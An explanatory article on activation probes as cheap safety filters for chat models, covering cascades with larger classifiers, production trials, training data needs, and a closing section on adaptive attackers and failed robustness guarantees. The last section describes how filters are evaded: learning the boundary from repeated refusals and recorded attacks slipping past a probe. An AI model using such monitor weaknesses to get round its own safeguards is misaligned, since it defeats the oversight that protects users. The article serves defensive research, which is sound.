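If the filter in the earlier example had the complex probe's rates for ordinary prompts, harmless security questions and short attacks, it would catch 4,571 harmful prompts and wrongly flag 9,955 harmless ones. About 31% of its flags would be right, up from 9%. Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds with false alarms in mind, counting one on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

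### Cheap screening before a stronger check

A filter with many false alarms can still be useful if its flags trigger a second check instead of a refusal. The filter in the base-rate example flags about 5% of all prompts, including 94.5% of the harmful ones. Sending only the flagged prompts to a large model would cut that model's compute by about 95% compared with checking every prompt.

Kramár and colleagues found that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a check by a language model. The best results came from using the probe's verdict when its score was clearly high or low and sending the roughly 8% of prompts in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either the probe or Gemini alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The research contributed to probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

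Anthropic's system gives a linear probe an even larger role. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that checks for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons while the chat model Claude is answering. The probe is a single direction in the combined activations of all the model's layers, and using fewer layers gave worse results. The team estimates that such a probe on a different model, with 27 billion parameters, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

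The training labels apply only to whole exchanges, but the probe has to score every token as it appears. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would teach the probe to give these high scores too. The team therefore gives more weight in training to the tokens that the probe already scores highest. It also averages the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm.

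In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the system combined both scores to decide whether to refuse. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, or about one in 110 of those the probe flagged. A filter that refused everything the probe flagged would therefore have been unusable. The system used about a fortieth as much compute as running one large classifier on everything.

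The earlier system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. But the single large classifier refused only 0.038% of requests, slightly fewer than the new system, so the probe's main contribution was to make the check use much less compute. The probe also made different mistakes from the second classifier, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

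A second check can also make the results worse. When Li and colleagues sent HoloAegis's uncertain cases to WildGuard, the AUC on ToxicChat rose to 0.975, better than either alone. On HarmBench it fell from 0.99 to 0.84, because WildGuard did worse than HoloAegis on those cases. On XSTest it rose from 0.62 to 0.94, but 96% of the texts were uncertain cases, so running HoloAegis first avoided few WildGuard calls.

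### How much data these probes need

Companies train their probes on far more than a list of word pairs. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on 3,175 prompts. Most were either short attacks that security experts had collected and labelled or short harmless prompts. They trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data.

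*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million labelled passages from about 52,000 conversations with AI agents. The probe, built at Reflection AI, is a small recurrent network with about 350,000 parameters. It updates a memory at every token, so each score can depend on what came earlier. Detection was still improving at a million passages.

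Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, used only about a quarter of their training exchanges, because adding more didn't improve their linear probe. A plausible reason for the difference is that a single direction stops improving after relatively few examples, while a recurrent network can keep learning how context changes the meaning of a passage. The two teams studied different harms and models, so this is only a guess.

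Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with the language model Kimi K3, setting both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in validation data. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi detected 72.7%, but the probe also wrongly flagged more harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). They were nearly equal at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, with the probe at 94.1% and Kimi at 92.6%. The probe therefore seems better mainly at locating the harmful passage, which is useful for stopping an agent before it acts.

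The language models did better in some other tests. On 3,217 harmless programming sessions, the probe wrongly flagged 0.56% and Kimi 0.03%, although Kimi judged whole sessions while the probe scored every token. The language models were also better at separating harmful from harmless single requests when the limit on false alarms was low. With 64 simultaneous users, running the probe slowed the monitored model's output by 0.6% with an additional graphics processor and by 4.8% without one.

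These production probes show that a small classifier on a frozen model can be a useful part of a safety system. They are weaker evidence that a direction computed from a few dozen word pairs in CLIP could do the same job, because they all use the activations of large chat models, which probably contain far more information about a request than CLIP's text vectors do.

### Determined adversaries

People who try to evade these filters can often succeed. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to a defence. Repeated attempts are a particular problem because attackers learn something about where the boundary is from every refusal, as *Disciplined Diffusion* points out. The paper's system therefore edits the harmful part of a picture instead of refusing to produce one.

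Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had got past their model's other safeguards. Their probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks, at least one successful attack went unflagged. The attacker also had no chance to adapt to the probe.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, looked for a mathematical guarantee that a classifier would flag every point in a region around known toxic texts. They trained three toxicity classifiers with a linear final layer and drew boxes around the vectors of those texts. The lowest toxicity score in a box is easy to calculate because it lies at the corner where every coordinate has its least toxic value. For all three classifiers, every box they tried contained points that would be classified as harmless.

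This is weak evidence that the classifiers are vulnerable in practice, because such corners are extreme. Suppose a direction weights 768 independent coordinates equally, and each can fall at most one unit below its average. The score at the corner is then $768/\sqrt{768}$, or about 28 units, below average, while the scores of real texts typically vary by less than one unit. Kezins and colleagues couldn't produce a text for any of these points, and such texts may not exist. Their result rules out a guarantee for these boxes, but it doesn't show how easily someone could get past the classifiers.
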